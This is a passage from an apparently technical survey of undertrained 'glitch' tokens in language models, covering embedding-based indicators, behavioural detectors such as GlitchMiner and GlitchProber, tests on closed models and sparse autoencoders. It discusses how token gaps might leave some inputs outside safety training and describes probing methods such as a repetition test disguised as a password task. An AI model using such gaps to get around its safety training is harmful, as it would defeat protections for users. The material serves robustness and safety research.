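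The English, code and mathematics texts that Liu and colleagues sampled contained no such tokens, but multilingual instruction data, which developers use in post-training, did. A pretraining gap could therefore worsen a post-training gap, because the affected languages would lose some of their post-training, including safety training. This is a conjecture, since Liu and colleagues measured text prediction, not safety. Many developers would avoid the problem by accident, because a popular fine-tuning method leaves the embeddings unchanged.

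### Unseen output embeddings move together

Output embeddings behave differently because the model scores every token in its vocabulary at every position. As before, a token *i* with the output embedding *uᵢ* gets the score *h · uᵢ*, which the model turns into a probability *pᵢ*. Training tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. Written out, the loss is

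log(sum of e^score over all tokens) − (score of the correct token)

Differentiating with respect to *uᵢ* gives *pᵢh* from the first part and, if token *i* is the correct one, −*h* from the second. The gradient is therefore

(*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*) *h*

where *yᵢ* is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others.

Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.29 and " SolidGoldMagikarp" 0.01, and the next token is "cat". The values of *pᵢ* − *yᵢ* are −0.3, 0.29 and 0.01. Training moves each embedding against its gradient, so "cat" moves towards *h* and the other two move away from it. The next time "dog" is correct, it will move towards *h*. But if " SolidGoldMagikarp" never occurs in the training data, its *y* is always 0, so every update pushes it away from the current *h*.

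The state *h* changes from one position to the next, but these states have a lot in common, so over many steps each unseen token's vector moves away from roughly the same average state. These vectors start out pointing in random directions and end up pointing in similar ones. The push weakens over time because *p* gets smaller as a token's score falls.

Land and Bartolo suggest that the model benefits from this arrangement. If *h* always contains a fixed component and the unused tokens all point away from it, the model can give them all a very low score at once.

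The calculation also explains why tied models have no near-zero embeddings. These models use a single table for input and output, so the output updates also change a token's input embedding and keep weight decay from shrinking it to zero. The embeddings of rare tokens may even be unusually long. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that many of the longest output embeddings in GPT-2, a tied model, belong to rare tokens, including known glitch tokens. Many of these tokens never occur in a sample of 9 billion tokens from OpenWebText. A search for short embeddings would therefore miss them.

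### Two indicators

Land and Bartolo turned these predictions into two indicators that rank every token in a vocabulary. For models with separate tables, they used the length of the input embedding. If token *i* has the embedding *eᵢ*, made up of *d* numbers, its length is

‖*eᵢ*‖ = √(*eᵢ*₁² + *eᵢ*₂² + … + *eᵢ*d²)

The shortest embeddings are the most suspect.

For tied models, they compared directions. They began with *k* tokens that were known to be unused, such as placeholders a developer had reserved for later, and averaged their output embeddings to get a reference vector:

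*r* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₖ) / *k*

They then calculated each token's cosine distance from *r*:

distance of token *i* = 1 − (*uᵢ · r*) / (‖*uᵢ*‖ ‖*r*‖)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. The smaller the distance, the more likely the token is to be undertrained.

The second method needs tokens that are known to be unused, which a developer can create in advance. *MUTANT* (2025) describes tied models trained with a few dummy tokens that never appeared in the training text. The average of the dummy tokens' embeddings served as the reference for comparing two tokenizers, ordinary BPE and one that filled the last tenth of its vocabulary with multi-word tokens. The tokenizer with multi-word tokens produced far fewer suspected undertrained tokens.

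Embeddings can also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to rarity. In Google's Gemma models, nearly all embeddings point in similar directions. Land and Bartolo tried to correct for this by subtracting the average embedding, and separately by removing the strongest shared direction. Neither correction helped consistently. In Cohere's Command R, the uncorrected cosine distance led to 306 confirmed tokens, and the corrected versions led to 302 and 301.

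### A check against real training counts

OLMo v1.7 offered a rare chance to test the indicators, because its developers could provide counts of how often each token occurred in the first pass through the training text. All the indicators correlated strongly with these counts, from tokens that hardly occurred to those that occurred billions of times.

Land and Bartolo also gave their prompting test, which checks whether a model can repeat a token, to nearly the whole vocabulary. Of 49,575 tokens, 191 failed. The 993 tokens with the shortest input embeddings included 175 of these failures, so anyone who tested only that 2% would have found 92% of them. (Other indicators found up to 179, which probably explains the figure of 178 in the survey's main results.)

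Of the 993 suspect tokens, 18% failed, compared with 0.03% of the remaining tokens. The ranking is therefore a very efficient way to choose which tokens to test, but the tests are still needed, because 818 of the suspect tokens passed.

The check covers only one model, which suits the method. An earlier version, OLMo v1, had no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo could not use the length of the input embeddings and had to rely on the output embeddings. The amount of weight decay is often poorly documented, so someone examining an unfamiliar model may not know whether input embedding length is a usable measure.

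### Why the counts differ between models

The survey's counts vary enormously:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 / 993 | 0.02% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 / 5,012 | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 0.06% |
| Llama 2 70B | 32,000 | 32 / 639 | 0.10% |
| Command R | 255,029 | 306 / 5,012 | 0.12% |
| StableLM2 12B | 100,288 | 138 / 1,997 | 0.14% |
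| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 0.31% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 / 999 | 0.40% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 1.6% |

Part of the explanation is that the tokenizer and the model were trained on different text, as in the earlier comparison of GPT-NeoX with GPT-J. For Qwen1.5, Alibaba took OpenAI's tokenizer of about 100,000 tokens and added some 50,000 more, including archaic Chinese characters and Korean characters that are valid but never occur in normal writing. In Qwen1.5 32B, 83% of the candidates failed, so there are probably many more undertrained tokens outside the 2% that Land and Bartolo tested.

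Borrowing a tokenizer doesn't always produce this many undertrained tokens. StableLM2 uses almost the same OpenAI tokenizer, without Alibaba's additions, and has only 138 confirmed ones, so the additions probably account for a large part of Qwen1.5's total.

Models with the same vocabulary can also differ in how many confirmed undertrained tokens they have. Gemma 2B has four times as many as Gemma 7B, and Command R has four times as many as the larger Command R+. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a token, or their developers may have trained them on more text. The Llama 2 models show the opposite pattern, but the counts are so small that the difference may mean little.

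### How precisely length measures exposure

Zhang and colleagues estimated how often each byte appeared in the training data of four recent models. They used spare rows in the embedding table, which often exist only to round up its size, as a reference for zero exposure. Qwen3.8 has 243 of these rows, and no text can select them. In the 27-billion-weight version, the spare rows have a median length of 0.23, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens, so it is easy to tell a token that was absent from training from one that was common in it.

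Length is much less reliable for finer distinctions in frequency. In the same model, the typical length rises from 0.78 for tokens that make up about one in 180 million of the text to 1.11 for those at about one in 5,600, then falls to 1.05 for the most common tokens. In Qwen3.5-9B, which has the same vocabulary, the decline begins at much rarer tokens, about one in 180,000, so a middling length could belong to a fairly rare token or a very common one.

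Zhang and colleagues used these curves to estimate how often the models had seen the bytes that encode non-English characters, and compared the results with estimates from public text. The two sets of estimates agreed almost exactly for one model and to within a factor of four for Qwen3.8. For the other two, the estimates from length were 50 to 60 times too low.

Embedding length has one advantage over counting tokens in a sample of text, because it can show that a token was trained even when the sample doesn't contain it. Zhang and colleagues found no instances of three valid but very rare bytes in the 540 megabytes of text they searched, but Qwen3.8's embeddings for those bytes are clearly trained.

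### What the embeddings of gpt-oss suggest

OpenAI released the weights of two models called gpt-oss in August 2025 but described their training text only in general terms. The models have nearly the same tokenizer as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so their embeddings also offer clues about models whose weights are secret.

About 936 of the 201,088 embeddings in gpt-oss have lengths of around 2, whereas the longest exceed 240. Unsurprisingly, nearly all of the short ones belong to reserved special tokens or bytes that valid text cannot contain. One exception is a garbled sequence that seems to combine two Chinese characters stored in different encodings. Training probably never used these tokens, so they reveal little about the training text beyond what it left out.

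If weight decay made these embeddings short, their length should also reveal how long training lasted. Rearranging the decay formula gives

*T* ≈ log(starting length / final length) / (ηλ)

This works only if the input and output tables are separate and OpenAI applied weight decay to the embeddings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a combined size of 1.16 billion weights for the input and output embeddings. One table of 201,088 tokens with 2,880 numbers each would have only half that, 579 million, so the tables must be separate.

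The second condition is doubtful. Liu and colleagues found no near-zero embeddings in gpt-oss. A length of 2 is also not especially short for an embedding still at its starting values. Many developers start with random values with a typical size of 0.02, and a vector of 2,880 such values has a length of only about 1.07. OpenAI may have started with larger values and let them decay, or applied no decay to the embeddings. Without the starting length, the formula cannot give the number of steps.

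The long embeddings are harder to explain. The longest among English tokens include those of " accordingly", " code" and "Moreover", which are common in reasoning and programming. Perhaps reinforcement learning on such tasks came last and lengthened their embeddings. But some of the longest embeddings for other scripts belong to Abkhaz word fragments and to Chinese phrases from gambling and pornography websites, which should be rare in carefully filtered training text.

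Prompting shows that the models saw at least some of these phrases in training. A model gets no information from a single token about the characters in it, so a model that translates the token correctly must have learned its meaning from training text. In a test of 49 Chinese tokens with very long embeddings, gpt-oss-120b translated 10 correctly in all four attempts and 26 in none. GPT-5 translated 18 correctly in every attempt and 19 in none. Claude 4, the control, answered correctly every time, presumably because its tokenizer splits the phrases into ordinary pieces.

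This is good evidence that OpenAI's training text contained some spam, but it doesn't show where the spam came from. Phrases that the models recognised tended to have more search results on GitHub, where people keep code and lists of words to block. The correlation was moderate, at 0.45, and those phrases may just be more common everywhere.

It is also unclear why the unrecognised tokens have long embeddings. Spam may repeat the same phrases so often that training overexposes the model to them. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) proposes this explanation for groups of objectionable words that stand out in the output table of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and contrasts them with glitch tokens, which it attributes to too little exposure. But a model that had seen a phrase very often should be able to translate it, and gpt-oss-120b failed completely on about half of the 49.

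An embedding's length depends on its starting value, the amount of decay, the token's frequency and the size of the updates at each stage of training. Separating these causes would require retraining the model while changing one of them at a time, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for gpt-oss.

### Tokens that can never be the top choice

An output embedding's position relative to the others can matter as well as its length and direction. The output embeddings can be pictured as a cloud of points, and the model can never rank a token first if its embedding lies inside the cloud, surrounded by others.

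If a token's output embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, its score, *h · u*, is the same weighted average of their scores. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so for any *h*, at least one of those other tokens scores at least as high.

Four tokens could lie at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a fifth inside it at (0.2, 0.1). Even if *h* is (0.2, 0.1), pointing straight at the fifth token, that token scores only 0.05, while the one at (1, 1) scores 0.3. At temperature 0, the model always writes the highest-scoring token, so it would never write the fifth.

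Being surrounded by other tokens' embeddings is probably not the main explanation for glitch tokens, though it seems to fit the first reports, in which many of the strings lay near the average of all the embeddings and GPT-3 could not repeat them. A point is much harder to surround in hundreds of dimensions than in two. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) describes earlier work by Demeter and colleagues, who proved that a surrounded token cannot get the highest score and found that the effect began to fade once embeddings had 200 numbers. Even the smallest GPT-2 has 768. Some models, including GPT-J, also add a separate constant to each token's score, which can allow a surrounded token to score highest.

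An unseen token usually gets a low score simply because training has pushed its output embedding away from the hidden states that typically occur. Some other hidden state *h* could still give it the highest score.

### Irregular neighbourhoods

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, looked for tokens whose surroundings have an unusual shape. Many theories of language models assume that input embeddings lie on a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat up close. On such a surface, the number of tokens within a distance *r* of a given token grows in proportion to *r*ᵈ, where *d* is the surface's number of dimensions. Plotting this number against *r* on logarithmic scales gives a straight line with slope *d*.

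Robinson and colleagues drew this line for every token in four models and tested for sudden changes in slope. They found significant changes at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 54 in Pythia 6.9B, 40 in Mistral 7B and 33 in Llemma 7B. They also tested a looser assumption, that the slope can fall but not rise as the distance grows. Far fewer tokens violated it, and none did in Pythia.

It is unclear whether these irregularities have much to do with undertraining. Pythia's irregular tokens are nearly all word fragments that mean little on their own, much like the undertrained tokens in Land and Bartolo's lists. But Robinson and colleagues suspect that words with several meanings are often responsible, and their examples include "affect" and "monitor", which are not rare. Comparing the irregular tokens with their training counts, which are available for Pythia, could distinguish the two causes, but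 the study does not do this.

Training must play some part, since Mistral and Llemma have identical vocabularies but different irregular tokens.

Robinson and colleagues also predict that if two prompts mean the same thing and only one contains an irregular token, the model's answers to that one will be less stable. They prove that irregularities can carry through to a model's output under certain conditions, which Mistral and Pythia appear to meet. Whether GPT-2 and Llemma meet them depends on how the researchers estimate the dimension. They left experiments on the models' answers for later.

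A related paper, *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025), uses Llemma's responses to estimate the dimension of the token space near each of 200 tokens and compares the results with the embeddings. This tests whether the geometry can be detected from the model's responses, not whether irregular tokens make the model less reliable.

### Exposure is not behaviour

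A token's embedding can show that training probably missed the token, but not how the model will handle it. Most of the OLMo tokens whose embeddings looked undertrained passed the repetition test. Conversely, the embeddings of the special token that marks the start of a text in AI21's Jamba model show that training used it, yet in Land and Bartolo's tests the model never gave it a probability of more than about one in 100 million. This is probably because the token had only appeared in the model's input and the model had never needed to predict it.

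Some evidence links short embeddings to unstable behaviour. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) examines what happens when a tokenizer splits text in unusual ways. It sorts the resulting sequences into robust and sensitive groups, and uses the length of the shortest embedding in each sequence as a sign of undertraining. The shortest embeddings were consistently shorter in the sensitive group. This is only a correlation, and it may partly reflect the number of tokens, since a sequence with more tokens is more likely to include a short embedding by chance.

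For safety, the most serious limitation of embedding indicators is that published weights combine the effects of pretraining and post-training. Pretraining uses so much more text that it largely determines whether a token's embedding looks trained. The indicators can therefore detect pretraining gaps, where the model usually lacks the knowledge to be dangerous, but can rarely detect post-training gaps. If a data format is common in pretraining but absent from every example of a refusal, all its tokens will have normal embeddings.

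## Testing every token by behaviour

The usual way to find out what a model does with a token is to ask the model to repeat it. A program can check each reply against the token, so the test can cover an entire vocabulary. But the number of failures depends heavily on how the request is worded and what counts as a failure. For versions of Llama 2 7B, published failure rates range from 0.06% to 20% of the vocabulary.

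### The repetition test

Rumbelow and Watkins judged GPT-3 by the text it wrote. Land and Bartolo instead measured the probability the model gave to the correct token, which also shows how close a wrong answer was. They used three prompts. The first describes a device that repeats its input exactly, and shows it copying the token 19 times. The second is a conversation with an assistant that explains what phrases mean and starts each answer with the phrase itself. The third is the token written several times in a row. All three also work on base models, because continuing the pattern gives the correct answer.

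After each of three prompts, the model writes three tokens at temperature 0. Land and Bartolo record the tested token's highest probability at any of the three positions, then take the highest value across the prompts. They count the token as confirmed undertrained if that value is below 1%, so a token that scores 0.2%, 0.5% and 3% is not confirmed. The prompts differ in their quotation marks and spacing, so a token isn't confirmed merely because the model is more likely to write the same word without its leading space.

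Because it is so strict, the test misses some troublesome tokens. A token with a probability of 5% passes, although the model would normally write something else. The test also occasionally raises false alarms. A model with a strong bias towards English may always translate a foreign word instead of copying it, which suggests that it has learned the word quite well. Land and Bartolo leave out unreachable tokens and tokens that hold only part of a character, because they can't automatically build suitable prompts for them.

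### GlitchHunter and clusters of embeddings

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, added two tasks. They asked seven models, including GPT-4, to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters, and count its characters. Each prompt contained worked examples and the opening words of the answer. A token counted as a glitch token if a model failed any of the tasks on it. The models used three vocabularies with 182,517 tokens in total, of which 7,895 were glitch tokens.

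Testing a whole vocabulary took about six hours per model in their later experiments, so they built GlitchHunter to avoid most of the testing. It uses their observation that the input embeddings of failing tokens tend to lie close together.

GlitchHunter first links every token to its 50 nearest neighbours. The strength of a link is

exp(−(*d* − ρ) / σ)

where *d* is the distance between the two tokens, ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and σ adjusts for how crowded the area is. Next, a standard method for finding communities in networks, the Leiden algorithm, divides the tokens into many small clusters. GlitchHunter tests 5% of each cluster and drops the clusters where too few tokens fail. It then rebuilds the links among the remaining tokens and repeats the process until a round removes nothing.

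Two measures describe how well such a detector works. *Precision* is the share of flagged tokens that really are glitch tokens, and *recall* is the share of all glitch tokens that the detector flags. On eight open models, GlitchHunter had an average precision of 99.44% and an average recall of 63.20%. It took about 83 minutes per model, compared with 365 for a full test. (Li and colleagues give an average of 73 minutes, but their times for the individual models average 83.)

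The recall figure is doubtful. For comparison, Li and colleagues flagged a random half of each vocabulary, which should catch about half of the glitch tokens, but they report a recall of about 39% for nearly every model. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the number of glitch tokens in the random half implies a total of about 1,800, whereas the recall figures imply about 2,300. GlitchHunter also did much worse when other teams tested it.

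### GlitchProber and activity inside the model

One of those teams, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), developed a detector that goes beyond the embeddings. (This is a different group from the one that studied byte tokens.) *GlitchProber* recorded two kinds of internal activity while models read a request to repeat a token: attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, and activity in the MLP, the part of each layer that processes one position at a time. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, glitch tokens and normal tokens differed most in the later layers, roughly from layer 19 of 32 onwards.

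GlitchProber first runs the repetition test on a random 10% of the vocabulary. It records the model's activity for each of these tokens and compresses it to 75 numbers. It then trains a support vector machine, a simple classifier, to separate the tokens that failed from those that passed. Finally, it applies the classifier to the other 90% of the vocabulary and runs the repetition test on every token flagged.

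GlitchProber's reported precision is 100% because its final check is the same test that defines a glitch token, and it reports only tokens that fail. Its recall, a more informative measure, averaged 64.47% across five models, compared with 26.52% for GlitchHunter.

GlitchProber took 89 minutes per model on average, GlitchHunter 473 and an exhaustive search 1,610. Most of the saving comes from classifying each token in one pass through the model, whereas a written reply takes about 20. The comparison probably overstates GlitchProber's advantage, though, because the exhaustive search also included spelling and counting tasks.

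The classifier learns to predict failure on one task, whatever the cause. If long strings of punctuation are hard to copy, it can learn to recognise punctuation. Its success therefore doesn't show that the tokens it finds are undertrained.

### GlitchMiner and uncertainty

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) argues that testing with a single prompt is fragile, because a small change in wording can turn a failure into a success. It counts a token as a glitch token only if the model's top choice is wrong on all three of the paper's prompts.

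To find such tokens, they assume that a glitch token leaves the model unsure what to write next. They measure this uncertainty by entropy:

*H* = −(sum of *p* log *p* over all tokens)

Entropy is 0 if the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. Entropy would be almost 12 if all 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary were equally likely.

Calculating the entropy for every token would be slow, so GlitchMiner estimates it. It begins at one token, *c*, by default the one with the shortest embedding, and considers the 32 tokens nearest to it. For each neighbour *t*, the estimate is

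*H*(*t*) ≈ *H*(*c*) + ∇*H*(*c*) · (*eₜ* − *e꜀*)

Here *eₜ* and *e꜀* are the embeddings of *t* and *c*, and the gradient ∇*H*(*c*) measures how the entropy changes as *c*'s embedding moves slightly. A single gradient therefore gives all 32 estimates, but they are reliable only for tokens close to *c*. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbours with the highest estimates, moves to the one whose actual entropy is highest, and repeats the process from there.

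Wu and colleagues compared methods by how many glitch tokens each found among a fixed number of candidates, and did not report recall. With 2,000 candidates per model, GlitchMiner found an average of 980 glitch tokens across ten models, Land and Bartolo's embedding ranking found 886, and GlitchHunter found 83, though GlitchHunter isn't designed to rank tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the embedding ranking found more glitch tokens than GlitchMiner (1,893 versus 1,839).

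The method can miss tokens that a model confidently misreads, as when ChatGPT treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute". The search selects tokens that produce high entropy, but entropy is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one wrong word.

### GlitchQuiz and the ten-model count

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) presented GlitchQuiz in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* at the USENIX Security conference in August. It uses the same three tasks that Li and colleagues used, with a wider range of prompts. Tang and colleagues report that it outperforms earlier detectors.

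In October 2026, Tang and colleagues ran these tasks on every token of ten models in the GlitchPatch study. Testing every token avoids the problem of recall, but it takes a lot of compute. At one prompt per task, the ten vocabularies require about 5.5 million replies of up to 64 tokens each.

To be scored as correct, the repeated string must match the original byte for byte, the spelling must list every character in order, and the count must be exact.

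| Model | Vocabulary | Fail at least one task | Share | Fail repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 29,451 | 11.86% | 16,884 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 15,878 | 12.38% | 10,049 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 248,320 | 31,040 | 12.50% | 17,377 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 20,444 | 13.20% | 12,204 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 36,045 | 13.75% | 21,740 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 248,320 | 35,261 | 14.20% | 18,444 |
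| DeepSeek-VL2 | 129,280 | 20,426 | 15.80% | 11,126 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 22,026 | 17.17% | 11,733 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 262,144 | 48,287 | 18.42% | 23,464 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 32,000 | 6,240 | 19.50% | 3,058 |

A large vocabulary doesn't explain a high failure rate, since Mistral has the smallest vocabulary and the highest rate. The models differ less on repetition alone, where between 6.8% and 9.6% of tokens fail.

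### From 556 tokens to 22,026

The 22,026 tokens that failed in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct make up 17.17% of its vocabulary, whereas the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B make up 0.43%. Most of that gap is probably due to differences between the tests.

Tang and colleagues counted their results again under narrower definitions, which shows how much each task contributes. Of the 22,026 tokens, 5,447 failed only the counting task. Another 4,846 could be repeated but not spelled. The remaining 11,733 failed repetition. Dropping the spelling and counting tasks cuts the total by nearly half but still leaves 21 times as many tokens as Land and Bartolo confirmed.

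Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what counts as a failed repetition. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Wu and colleagues counted a token as failed unless it was the model's top choice on at least one prompt where it was the correct answer. Of the 2,000 candidates that Land and Bartolo's method ranked highest, 935 (47%) failed this test. When Land and Bartolo applied their own 1% threshold to 2,540 similarly chosen tokens in Llama 3 8B, 22% failed. The models are not identical, but the looser threshold probably explains much of the difference.

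GlitchMiner's search of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found 568 glitch tokens among its first 1,000 candidates and 596 among the next 1,000. The rate had not fallen, so a full search by this standard would find well over the 1,164 found so far.

Land and Bartolo tested only 2% of the vocabulary, but this probably matters less, since they found few further failures when they checked the remaining tokens in OLMo. Many tokens outside that 2% could still fail under a looser criterion.

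The scoring rules also add failures. Land and Bartolo noticed that models often drop a leading space after a quotation mark, even with normal tokens, which would be wrong under an exact byte match. Tang and colleagues also include tokens made of incomplete characters, which Land and Bartolo exclude. If the bytes in these tokens don't form valid text, they expect the model to list the bytes one by one.

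Llama 2 7B shows how much difference the wording can make, because four teams tested versions of it:

| Team | Version | A token counts if | Tokens tested | Tokens counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Base | its probability stays below 1% on three prompts | 639 | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | Chat | it is never the top choice on three prompts | 2,000 | 532 |
| Li and colleagues | Chat | it fails repetition, spelling or counting, with worked examples | all 32,000 | about 1,800 to 2,300 |
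| Zhang and colleagues (GlitchProber) | Chat | it fails one plain request to repeat it | all 32,000 | 6,425 |

In the last two rows, Zhang and colleagues counted about three times as many failures with one task as Li and colleagues did with three. The most likely reason is that Li and colleagues showed the model how to answer and supplied the first words of the reply. The model may be able to repeat many of the 6,425 tokens, even though it didn't in response to Zhang and colleagues' particular question.

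### Why spelling and counting measure something else

A model receives "hierarchy" as one token, so it can learn the spelling only from text that reveals it, such as a spelling list or a hyphenated version. A word can therefore occur millions of times in training without the model learning to spell it reliably. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 spelled "hierarchy", which is not a rare word, as "h-y-p-h-e-r-a-r-c-h-y".

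Comparing the two Llama 3.1 models supports this interpretation. They have the same vocabulary, and Meta presumably trained them on much the same text, so they should have similar undertrained tokens. The larger model does slightly better at repetition and far better at counting:

| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails repetition | 11,733 | 10,049 | −14% |
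| Passes repetition, fails spelling | 4,846 | 3,439 | −29% |
| Fails only counting | 5,447 | 2,390 | −56% |

The two Gemma 4 models show the same pattern. The larger one has 7% fewer repetition failures and 51% fewer tokens that fail only the counting task. Counting seems to depend mainly on a model's general skill. Tang and colleagues also turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Qwen models, which might otherwise have spelled out a token before counting its letters.

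Tang and colleagues argue that these failures are not a general weakness. At least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting task, so the models can count characters and the failures must be largely specific to certain tokens. That is a fair point, but it doesn't show that those tokens are undertrained, since other factors matter too. For example, characters are harder to count in longer tokens. A better test would compare tokens of the same length that differ in how often they appeared in training.

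Li and colleagues' results suggest that many glitch tokens are common. For each model, they counted how often the tokens it failed on appeared in three public collections of chat and instruction data. On average, these tokens made up 2 to 3% of the text. Vicuna-13B, a model derived from Llama, failed on roughly 4 to 5% of its vocabulary, and those tokens made up 3.7 to 6.7% of the text. One of them was "doesn", which appears whenever someone writes "doesn't". If most of these tokens were undertrained, they would hardly occur in ordinary text.

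A repetition test can also count successful safety training as a defect, because a model may refuse to repeat an offensive word. Li and colleagues listed one such refusal by GPT-4 among the symptoms of glitch tokens, even though their formal definition excludes safety objections. Such replies made up only 1% of GPT-4's repetition failures, so they barely affect the count.

The broad definition is still useful for finding errors, since a programmer whose software garbles a product name needs to know about the failure whatever its cause. But the definition is a poor guide to gaps in training, and it is even less useful for measuring safety, because none of the three tasks includes a harmful request. People also now use the term "glitch token" rather loosely. Tang and colleagues cite the Claude Opus 5 episode as a recent example, although an unfinished message triggered it rather than a particular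 token.

### Word fragments

Even the repetition test combines at least two kinds of failure. People experimenting with GPT-3 and GPT-J in 2023 noticed that the models struggled with "headless" fragments, such as "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately", as well as true glitch tokens, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd". They suspected these were separate problems.

A fragment like "acebook" may be well trained, but it nearly always follows a capital F in the training text. When a user asks for it alone, the model tends to write the whole word, as if correcting a typo. ChatGPT did much the same with "ysics".

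GPT-3 seemed unable to identify the token " SolidGoldMagikarp" at all. An unidentified token might disturb how the model reads the rest of a request, but a fragment that the model mistakes for a typing error probably won't, so the difference matters for safety research.

The distinction isn't perfect, because some fragments, such as "rastructure", are leftovers of merging and may be undertrained too. One way to separate the two kinds is to show the model many examples of the token being copied, as Land and Bartolo do. The examples make clear that no correction is wanted, so the model should find a well-trained fragment easy to repeat. If it still gives the token a probability below 1%, it probably hasn't learned the token.

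Many other failures involve symbols rather than fragments or names. In GPT-4, 72% of the repetition failures were what Li and colleagues call "random characters", in which a token consists entirely of punctuation or other symbols and the model returns a different string of symbols. Miscopying a row of brackets is much less mysterious than answering a question about a username with an insult.

### Testing closed models

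None of the search methods works through an ordinary chat interface. GlitchHunter needs the model's embeddings, GlitchProber its internal activity, and GlitchMiner its gradients. Land and Bartolo's 1% test needs the probability of a chosen token, which a chat service usually doesn't show. The simplest form of the repetition test is still possible in a chat interface because it needs only a prompt and a reply.

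The main difficulty is knowing which tokens to test. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, so Li and colleagues could run their three tasks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's developer interface. The two models use the same tokenizer and shared 1,827 glitch tokens, about 65% of all those found in either model. To shorten the search, Land and Bartolo took undertrained tokens from open models that use OpenAI's tokenizer and tested them on the closed models.

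For these tests, Land and Bartolo disguised the repetition test as a programming task. They gave the model a list of "passwords" that contained suspect tokens and asked it to put each one on a separate line, unchanged. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong, and some then failed to distinguish their wrong answers from the originals. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer with its own undertrained tokens, including one that appeared to make the model end its reply.

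Anthropic had published a tokenizer for Claude 2, so Land and Bartolo searched it for long tokens contained in even longer ones, since the shorter ones are likely to be leftovers of merging. One example is "TrileptonPatTuple", part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC". Some of the candidates caused errors in Claude 2.1. None did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer, so these strings were probably no longer single tokens. Claude 3 could still have had other undertrained tokens.

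Repetition failures can also reveal where a model came from. Mistral's "medium" model, available only as a service, failed to repeat strings that are typically undertrained in Llama 2. This was consistent with evidence from a leaked early version that Mistral had built the model from Llama 2 70B.

A control makes such results more convincing. Li and colleagues asked an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, about the game studio Nitrome. When they wrote "The Nitrome", the tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model answered sensibly. When they deleted the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token and the model started discussing curry. The wording was otherwise the same, so the change in tokens is the most likely cause. Anyone with access to the tokenizer can repeat this comparison on a closed model.

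Developers can automate these checks with the testing tool garak, which includes a probe that tries 100 potential glitch tokens. The probe is off by default. A model may handle all 100 correctly only because its tokenizer splits those strings into ordinary tokens.

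## Rare features inside the network

If safety training rarely activated some of a model's internal features, it could leave a post-training gap that no vocabulary test would detect. Researchers must find these features before they can look for such gaps, but their standard tool, the sparse autoencoder, is worst at finding rare features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each layer, a model represents the current token and its context as a list of numbers called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. Models seem to represent far more features than that by using directions that overlap slightly. As a result, a single number rarely means anything by itself.

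A sparse autoencoder tries to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list, its dictionary. The encoder calculates how active each entry in the dictionary is. For an activation *x*, the strength of entry *i* is

*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ · x* + *bᵢ*)

where *wᵢ* and *bᵢ* are numbers that the autoencoder learns. The decoder then multiplies each strength by the entry's direction, *dᵢ*, and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation:

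*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

If every direction has length 1, training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes the autoencoder to use fewer entries at once.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder's dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The third entry can reconstruct the activation perfectly with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. The first two can also reconstruct it perfectly, with strengths of 3 and 4, but the penalty is 7λ, so training favours the single entry. Now suppose the dictionary has room for only two entries and activations like (3, 4) hardly ever occur. A separate entry for them would reduce the average penalty so little that the loss is lower with the two common entries. The autoencoder can still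 reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but it has no entry for the rare feature.

Some newer designs have no penalty and simply keep the *k* strongest entries for each input. The best known is called TopK.

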